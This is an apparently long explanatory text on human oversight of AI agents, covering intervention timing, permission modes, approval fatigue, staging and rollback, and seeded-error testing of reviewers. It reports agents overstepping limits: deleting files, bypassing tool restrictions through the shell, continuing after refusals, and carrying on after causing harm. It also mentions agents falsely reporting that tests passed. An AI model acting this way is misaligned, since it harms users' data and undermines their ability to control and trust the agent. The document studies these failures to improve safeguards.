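A person who notices an error has to decide whether to step in or let the agent deal with it. Duan, Jia and colleagues studied this choice in *When to Intervene?* (2026), using ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked errors in the runs, and three researchers checked them to produce a final set of 1,403 errors. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8.

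Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without help. The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but different agents did the two kinds of task, so the type of task may not explain the difference. On desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are now old, and newer ones may recover more often.

Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it typically did so about one step after making it. These times cover only errors that the agent went on to fix, and they measure how soon the agent noticed them, not how soon a person watching would have. An assumption that the agent never notices could stay hidden until the end of the task.

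Suppose a supervisor sees 100 errors on desktop tasks, about 55 of which would resolve without an interruption. If the supervisor waits two steps, about half of those 55 will have resolved, leaving about 73 errors, of which 45 will never resolve on their own. Waiting therefore raises the chance that a remaining error needs an interruption from 45% to about 62%. On web tasks, waiting three steps raises it from 67% to about 80%.

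Waiting a few steps takes little time, since events in Magentic-UI's runs are typically five seconds apart. At a similar pace, an agent could fix its error before a person had finished typing a correction. Waiting therefore makes sense when the agent can still reverse its error, but not when the next step is a payment or a deletion.

An unusually long run is another reason to check on the agent, and some of Dhanorkar's participants treated it as a warning sign. Mozannar and colleagues found that on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs 237 seconds. Hard tasks probably take longer and fail more often, but the warning is useful whatever the cause.

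An agent that corrects some of its errors can still fail because of one it leaves unfixed, so users have reason to keep checking after they see it correct itself. In runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, but only 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none.

Duan and colleagues also trained software to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the model behind the agent, the software flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed, so an interface that relied on it would miss at least a quarter of the errors that needed a person. The software was also given errors that the researchers had already marked, whereas a supervisor has to notice them first.

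The researchers did not intervene in any of the runs, so their data show what happens when a person waits, but not whether an interruption would have helped. That depends partly on whether the agent acts on the correction, and Magentic-UI failed to do so for three of the 12 people using it.

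## Approvals, permissions and undo

To interrupt an agent, a person has to notice a problem in time. An approval prompt removes that requirement by pausing the agent before it acts, which suits payments and deletions. But each prompt takes time to answer, and an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so most products let people choose how often the agent has to ask for approval.

### From asking every time to never asking

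A permission mode is a setting that determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent can read project files freely but asks before most edits, shell commands and network access. |
| Accept edits | The agent can also edit, move and delete files inside the project folder. |
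| Plan | The agent explores and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the project until the person approves it. |
| Auto | A second model, called the classifier, checks the riskier actions in place of the person. |
| Don't ask | The software refuses any action that would need a prompt, unless the person approved it in advance. |
| Bypass permissions | Almost every action runs at once, with no check. |

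People can add rules that allow particular actions, deny them or require approval first. For example, a developer could allow the command that runs the tests and deny any command that uploads code. Deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces these rules regardless of the model's output, but does not enforce standing instructions such as "never upload code" in this way.

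Most sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. Suppose the agent wants to run `git reset --hard`, which discards changes the developer has not committed to the project's history. The software first looks for a matching rule. If there is none, it allows actions that only read, or only edit files in the project folder. This command does neither, so it goes to the classifier with a note on whether there is uncommitted work. By default the classifier blocks the command, and the agent receives the reason and can then try another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person.

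The classifier also considers what the person has typed. A message clears a block only if it names the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the message also names the branch, meaning the line of work that the push would overwrite. The classifier treats "don't push" as a restriction, but that restriction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that has to hold.

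The same approach applies in the browser. In auto mode, Claude can use its Chrome extension to open an address the user named, but the classifier blocks actions that could send page content or login data to another site.

Other coding agents have different rules about when to ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the safeguards in six coding agents. By default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor can change any file in the project without asking, while Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent in VS Code ask first.

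### When to act without asking

Horvitz's 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces contains a rule for this choice. Let p be the probability that the person wants the action. If they do, acting gains b compared with doing nothing. If they don't, acting costs c. Acting is then worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should act when

p > c / (b + c).

Suppose an agent is clearing out old files. Deleting a file the user no longer needs gains 1 point, and deleting one they still need loses 19. The agent should be at least 95% sure that the user no longer needs a file before deleting it. If the software moves deleted files to a recycle bin, so that a mistaken deletion loses only 1 point, the agent needs to be only 50% sure.

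The agent can also ask the person before acting. In a simple version, each question takes time and attention worth k to the person, who always answers correctly. Asking is then worth pb − k. This is better than doing nothing when p > k/b, and better than acting without asking when p < 1 − k/c. With k = 0.1, the best choices are as follows.

| | Leave the file | Ask | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
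| No undo (c = 19) | Below 10% sure | 10% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |
| Recycle bin (c = 1) | Below 10% sure | 10% to 90% | Above 90% |

The 50% threshold applies only when the agent cannot ask the user. Undo still makes many questions unnecessary. For example, an agent that is 95% sure the user wants a file deleted should ask first if the deletion is permanent, but go ahead if the user can restore the file.

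Permission modes use rough categories because nobody can supply exact numbers for an agent's actions. A model's estimate of p may be wrong, and the harm from losing a file depends on what was in it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, explains that project edits skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control, the software that records changes to a project.

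The assumption that people answer correctly turns out to matter most.

### Prompts that hide the effect of an action

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of these, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

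Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given them enough information to decide (a few involved both). We can't estimate how often agents do damage from public reports, since people rarely write about sessions that went well, but the reports help explain how safeguards fail.

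In one example, Codex was asked to replace the word "hello" in a file. Its approval prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The user could approve the chain, and could also choose not to be asked about that editing command again. The prompt did not show the one-word change to the file.

A short command can be just as uninformative. `python3 setup.py` looks routine and shows only the script's name, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A developer who approves a command to build a project may also be letting a malicious code library read their passwords.

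Filters that block a list of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Blocking `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, leaves many other ways to delete it, including a line of Python. In 77 of the reports, agents could use the shell to bypass restrictions on the product's own file tools.

### How people answer

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring".

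People scrutinize some requests more than others. Three quarters (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Many also had firm limits; 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let an agent act as the computer's administrator. Only 23.4% would never let one delete files, perhaps because backups make deletions easier to undo.

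One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("do nothing that needs my password").

Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still be careless about permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code can't make up for careless approvals, because an agent that reads a secret or deletes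 a file outside the project may leave no trace in the code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards.

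Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without careful review. The survey can't show whether inspecting diffs caused this, and these developers may simply be more cautious people.

Both studies rely on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share of people who have grown careless is higher than a third.

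### How often people approve, and what they miss

According to usage records reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything.

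If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one will still approve 97, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself prove inattention. The contrast with plans suggests inattention more strongly, although people may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic therefore tested whether people would catch a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, but allowed six that testers had refused. Both missed the remaining 110.

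Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was promoting the feature that performed best in the comparison. Developers with real data at stake might refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to refuse far more to match the classifier.

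A prompt is worth showing only if the user's answer is informative, so these results change the calculation for the file-clearing agent. Suppose the user approves every wanted deletion but catches only 13.6% of the unwanted ones. Without undo, asking is now the best choice only when the agent is between about 94.8% and 96.1% sure the user wants the file deleted. Below that range the agent should leave the file, and above it the agent should delete without asking.

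The classifier also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, its fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This meant fewer needless interruptions but more missed dangers, which is the kind of trade-off Horvitz described.

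Most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier misjudged what the user had authorised. It identified the action as destructive but treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead to a wrong approval. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when the agent works on critical systems.

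Before auto mode became the default, experienced users had already moved away from approving each step. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study from early 2026, found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. People who approve each action have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it runs. The two trends suggest that people switch from checking every step to watching for trouble, but neither figure measures whether they interrupted at the right moments.

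### Rules written in advance

People who grow tired of prompts could instead set the agent's permissions once, before it starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives on everyday tasks, with 113 participants who did not work in software.

Every participant supervised the same simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. Each member of the third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending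 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Rules gave the weakest protection. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than people who approved each action, but they did not reliably save time when Yan included setup time. The agent completed 94.1% of the necessary actions with individual approval and 96.9% with automated review. Completion was also high with rules.

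The main reason was that people seldom used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. People who decided on each action individually allowed only 40%. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group, people had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Some of this gap comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private data weren't asked about private messages, so those who were asked were probably more permissive. That can't explain the whole gap, because even counting everyone, 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules let the agent read the messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who were asked to approve each action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

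The categories were also broad, so a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for as well as the lounge pass. Breadth doesn't explain the choices about private data, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though "never" would have blocked only overreach.

Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The results were similar without these extra participants. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group differed reliably from the individual approval group but not from the automated review group. The money and messages were imaginary. Overreach here means going beyond the assigned task, which people don't always mind. Nearly everyone, for instance, let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

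Automated review found every overreaching action, and people then approved almost half of them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* likewise found that the oversight strategy affected people's exposure to problematic actions more reliably than their success in correcting them. A designer who wants a firm boundary therefore has to have the software block some actions outright, as Claude Code's deny rules do.

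People may not notice when they lack such a boundary. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups.

Yan suggests that an interface could learn from repeated answers. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the interface could offer a rule that covers only that colleague. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a settled preference. Yan proposes asking the person to confirm the new rule, but this helps only if they read that question more carefully than the earlier ones.

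### Previews, checkpoints and rollback

A preview shows what an action will do before it takes effect, such as adding the two new lines of code in the login job. A shell command is harder to preview because its effects may depend on files and programs that the command doesn't name, so running it is often the only dependable way to find out what it does.

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, runs the command first and makes its effects permanent later. It has three main functions:

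- **Staging.** When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. At the end, the user sees a list of files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent cannot make that decision.
- **Snapshots.** YoloFS records a checkpoint after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier checkpoint and try another way.
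- **Permission by path.** When a program tries to open a protected file, YoloFS pauses it and asks about that file. The question is whether to allow reading a particular key, whichever command led to the attempt.

Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and they stayed in the staging area, where a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

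In the final review, someone still has to notice a bad change in what may be a long list, and people had the same difficulty with agents' traces. But an entry such as "deleted: thesis.docx" is easier to judge than the script that deleted the file, and one review replaces many prompts.

Ordinary version control offers some of this protection, and many developers rely on it. Git, the most common system, can restore any file version the developer has committed. It does not cover files outside the project or files the developer told it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. The agent can also delete Git's own records. Of the reports of harm and of demonstrated attacks, 42% involved something outside the project.

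Forking a run, as VibeTrace does, returns files to their earlier state only if something has saved them.

Rollback also works only if someone discovers the mistake. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, and in 68% the agent continued as if nothing had happened. The true share of users who notice at once is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't found. Suppose the user of the file-clearing agent notices 83% of wrong deletions in time to restore the file, with a loss of 1 each time, and loses 19 on each of the rest. The average loss from a wrong deletion is then about 4, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 50% to about 80%. The agent may therefore warrant much less autonomy if the recycle bin empties every night than if it keeps files for a month.

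### Actions that cannot be undone

In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, the user never recovered everything. In another 29%, the damage took considerable work to repair, for example from backups, and in 31% it was easy to reverse.

A file system can't undo some of an agent's actions. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, restoring the file that held it doesn't help, and the owner has to change the password. Whether a payment can be refunded depends on the seller. The user can apologize for an email, but the recipient will still have it.

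For these actions, the control has to come before the action. YoloFS blocks access to protected files until the user answers. Claude Code's classifier blocks many such actions by default, including sending sensitive data elsewhere, permanently destroying files that existed before the session and changing live systems. It is strictest about code and secrets. To send them outside, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

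Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. A prompt to delete a folder might then read "Git can restore 40 of these 52 files". This would direct attention to the 12 files that Git can't restore, although nobody has tested whether people would read such a prompt.

Some actions cannot be undone once they run, but a delay can give the person time to cancel them. Yan suggests a short countdown for this purpose. With a 30-second delay on an email, for example, the person can stop it from being sent, provided they are looking at the screen. A countdown does not help someone who has left the agent to work overnight, so it is safer for them to have the agent save the email as a draft.

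## Testing whether people catch an agent's errors

Approval prompts and previews only protect people who recognise a bad action when they see one. Anthropic could measure how often its testers recognised dangerous commands because it had written the commands itself. In ordinary use, nobody can count the errors people miss, because those errors look like correct work until they cause trouble.

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in an agent's output to see whether the person catches it. For the login job, a researcher could copy a correct repair and change one line of the copy so that the code accepts expired passwords. Some people would review the correct repair and others the altered one. Since only one line differs, the researcher knows exactly what a reviewer should find. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for overseeing AI in science: establish the answer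 independently, preserve a verified reference, and introduce one known change.

The test needs the correct version too. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error but would be no help to anyone.

### Confident programmers, missed faults

*Looks Fine to Me* applied this method to a coding agent. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom had noticed their own lapses only afterwards. One said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether people would look closely without something like that to alert them.

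Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Each person received six tasks. Two had correct code, two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem, and two had a silent defect, where the code was wrong but passed the checks. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should owe nothing, but the code gave a total of $50.

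Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight, and participants seemed to do much better on some than on others.

| Kind of oversight | How the researchers measured it | Result on silent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived: how well people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, out of 5 | Confidence was 4 or 5 in 79% of the tasks where the defect remained |
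| Behavioural: what people visibly did to check | Reading code, running examples, questioning the agent | People went beyond the required checks in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective: whether they found and fixed the fault | Fixed or not fixed | 28 of 71 fixed |

Many of these programmers' checks could not have exposed the fault, though a manager who surveyed the programmers or counted their checks would have concluded that oversight was working. In 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks, people examined a risk specific to the job, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and two more fixes reached in other ways bring the total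 to 28.

This breakdown is more useful to a designer than the overall rate. Suggesting a test that includes a refund might help someone who only reruns the supplied example. Someone who has already run that test and misread the result needs a clearer display of what the answer should have been.

Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that slowing people down would help them find more defects. People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured engagement by keystrokes would have rated them as less engaged than the others.

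Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart and breathing. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish faulty code from correct code, or fixed defects from missed ones. They mainly showed people becoming calmer over the session. The researchers averaged these signals over whole tasks, which could have hidden a brief moment of alarm, but none of these results would let an interface detect inattention from a person's eyes or pulse.

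The order of the tasks may also have mattered. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single correct task may undo this effect.

The 11 cases come from six people, so the result justifies a larger study but is not yet strong enough to base designs on. People also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so the failure did not clearly make them much better than usual at fixing defects, and the unusual figure is the 1 of 11.

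### Two shares instead of one score

A test should report at least the share of wrong outputs that people reject and the share of right outputs that they accept, because a combined score can improve while people catch no more errors, as happened in Bansal's experiment on explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

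Suppose people use two interfaces to review the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 76% | 84% |
| Cost, at 10 points per missed error and 1 per false rejection | 96 | 124 |

B's users make more correct decisions, but they miss 12 errors, while A's users miss only 8. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false rejection, A is the better interface. The two are equally good when a missed error is three times as bad.

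Accepting everything without review would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than A's users are. Rejecting everything and doing the work by hand would incur a penalty of 80 points, which is lower than with either interface. At these penalties, working by hand is therefore better than using the agent with A or B, assuming that people do the work correctly. A is the best of the four options only when the penalty for a missed error is between three and eight times the penalty for a false rejection.

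The two shares also mix together how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones and how ready they are to reject anything at all. Signal detection theory, a standard way of studying how people detect faint signals, separates these. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that people reject and F the share of right outputs that they reject. Then

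d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when people reject right and wrong outputs equally often, and rises as they get better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is positive when people lean towards accepting.

For A, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84, which gives a sensitivity of 1.09 and a bias of 0.29. For B, sensitivity is 1.39 and bias is 0.95. B's users are therefore better at telling good work from bad, but they are also much more willing to accept outputs. If they became strict enough to reject 16 right outputs, as A's users do, then under the model they would catch about 14 of the 20 errors, two more than A's users.

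So the best plan might be to keep B and make its users stricter, for example by reminding them how much harm a missed error can do. This assumes that people can become stricter without getting worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, which the designer would have to test. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct output, people should reject any output they think has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. Horvitz's rule for when a machine should act is based on the same kind of reasoning.

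Measuring low sensitivity does not show what caused it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that stop people noticing a warning sign, including poor interfaces, too little time to look, and gaps in attention, motivation and training.

### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Accepting a correct answer does not prove that someone relied on the AI, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. They propose two measures:

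- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer at first. In one experiment, 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, but relative self-reliance did not clearly change (72% without highlighting, 69% with it). People mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

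Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same stubbornness when they reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. (Berger and colleagues also calculate d′ and c, but count following correct advice as a hit, so a positive c in their paper means a tendency to reject.)

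The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, had no answer of their own to defend, which is probably part of the reason they accepted so much faulty code. People who delegate a job to an agent are usually in the same position. Schemmer's measures therefore suit only the few judgments that people can reasonably make before they see the agent's answer. For most agent work, it is more practical to measure the share of wrong outputs that people reject and the share of right outputs that they accept.

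Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used measures based on the plain shares, ten used Schemmer's, and two used a third scheme. Two papers that report "appropriate reliance" may therefore have measured different things.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that such measures treat every error alike, even when the AI's answer was nearly as likely to be right as the person's own. They measure the gap in payoffs between people and an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divide it into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

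Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school questions from Bansal's experiment and found that people had followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People therefore needed help working out which answers to doubt, and making them more sceptical in general would have done little to improve their results.

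### Error rates and choice of tasks

Researchers inflate error rates because they need enough errors to measure how often people catch them. Four of the six programs in *Looks Fine to Me* started out faulty. In Schemmer's experiment, half the advice was wrong, although the model's normal accuracy was 86%. A test needs about 97 wrong outputs per interface to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% catch rate from a 40% one. That means reviewing about 485 outputs per interface if one in five is wrong, and about 4,850 if one in fifty is. The test needs still more outputs if each person reviews several, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

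Frequent errors may also make people suspicious. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three tasks, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the fault. Practice, feedback and suspicion could each explain the improvement. If suspicion explains it, tests like this one overstate how many errors people catch in everyday use. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by planting one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, but it needed more than a thousand testers.

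The error rate can reverse which of two interfaces is better. Suppose that users of A and B miss the same share of errors and reject the same share of correct outputs as before, but only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. A's users still miss 8 errors but now reject 196 correct outputs, for a penalty of 276 points. B's users miss 12 errors and reject 49 correct outputs, for a penalty of 169. If a missed error still counts ten times as much as a false rejection, A is better than B only when more than about 7% of outputs are wrong. A designer should therefore calculate the penalty from the measured shares and the product's real error rate, though people may check differently when errors are rare.

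The choice of seeded errors matters just as much. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A tester could produce almost any success rate by choosing easier or harder defects. Comparisons between interfaces should use the same defects in both, preferably ones that agents have produced in practice, such as a report that all tests passed when none had run.

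Some real errors are hard to seed because they depend on the user. The agent that priced the aquarium visit assumed the family lived out of state, which was an error only if they lived in Washington State. A tester would therefore have to tell participants where they live, and that might give the error away.

Participants are often unfamiliar with the work as well. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and that many of the tasks did not match participants' expertise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. Developers who maintain their own company's payment system know the requirements and have more to lose, but they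 may also face far more code, so it is unclear whether they would catch more or fewer defects than the participants did.

### Planting errors in live work

Testing people during their normal work would solve several of these problems. Regulators have reason to be interested, because the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments in which overseers monitor a system and testers record whether they detect and override bad outputs. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but showing whether people press it when they should requires an experiment, which takes considerable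 expertise to run.

An employer could plant errors without telling anyone when, but a planted error that nobody catches may become a real one. If a tester changes a refund from $40 to $400 and the reviewer approves it, the software has to restore the right amount before any money moves and stop colleagues from relying on the false figure in the meantime. If the software cannot guarantee both, as with a change to a live system that takes effect at once, the employer should not plant errors.

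Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who know about the practice may dismiss a real fault as another test. Employers could reduce the harm by telling staff beforehand that such checks happen and by revealing each one immediately afterwards. The warning may make people more careful than usual, which would inflate the catch rate, but a comparison between two interfaces would still be fair if both groups had the same warning.

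The results should not be used to grade staff. Sixteen of the 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed one silent defect and missed the other, so a test with only one planted error would have made each of them look careful or careless depending on which defect it used. A missed error may also be due more to the product than to the reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight falls almost entirely on users, while products give them almost none of the mechanisms they would need to do it well.

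A less risky approach is to copy finished jobs from the previous month, add errors to some of the copies, and give staff paid time to review them. The material is realistic, and the added errors can't reach a customer. However, the staff know they are being tested, so the test measures what they can catch when they are looking for errors. They may catch less on a busy afternoon.

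## Inspection, questionnaires, simulated users and usage logs

Testing with seeded errors shows what people catch, but it requires a working product, prepared mistakes and many hours of people's time. A designer can find some faults with less effort. For example, an agent might prepare travel expense claims by reading an employee's receipts, entering the amounts in a form and submitting it for payment. An experienced inspector could see within minutes that the form has no undo button, but could not tell whether employees would notice a taxi fare of £48 entered as £480.

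### Inspecting an interface against a list

In an inspection, a few people with design experience check an interface against a list of principles and note where it breaks them. The best-known list for AI products is the 18 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, which Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2019. Some concern transparency, such as making clear how well the system works and why it did what it did. Others concern control, such as making it easy to dismiss or correct the system. To test how easily the expense agent can be corrected, an inspector would try to change one wrong amount and count the steps.

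"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" (Amershi et al., 2019) condensed more than 150 published design recommendations into a set of guidelines. In the study, 49 design practitioners then looked for cases where 20 popular AI products followed or broke them. The results showed that practitioners could understand and apply the guidelines, but did not show that following them leads to better decisions. The products were mostly systems such as recommenders and voice assistants, and none of the guidelines covers reviewing an agent's plan or undoing a chain of actions.

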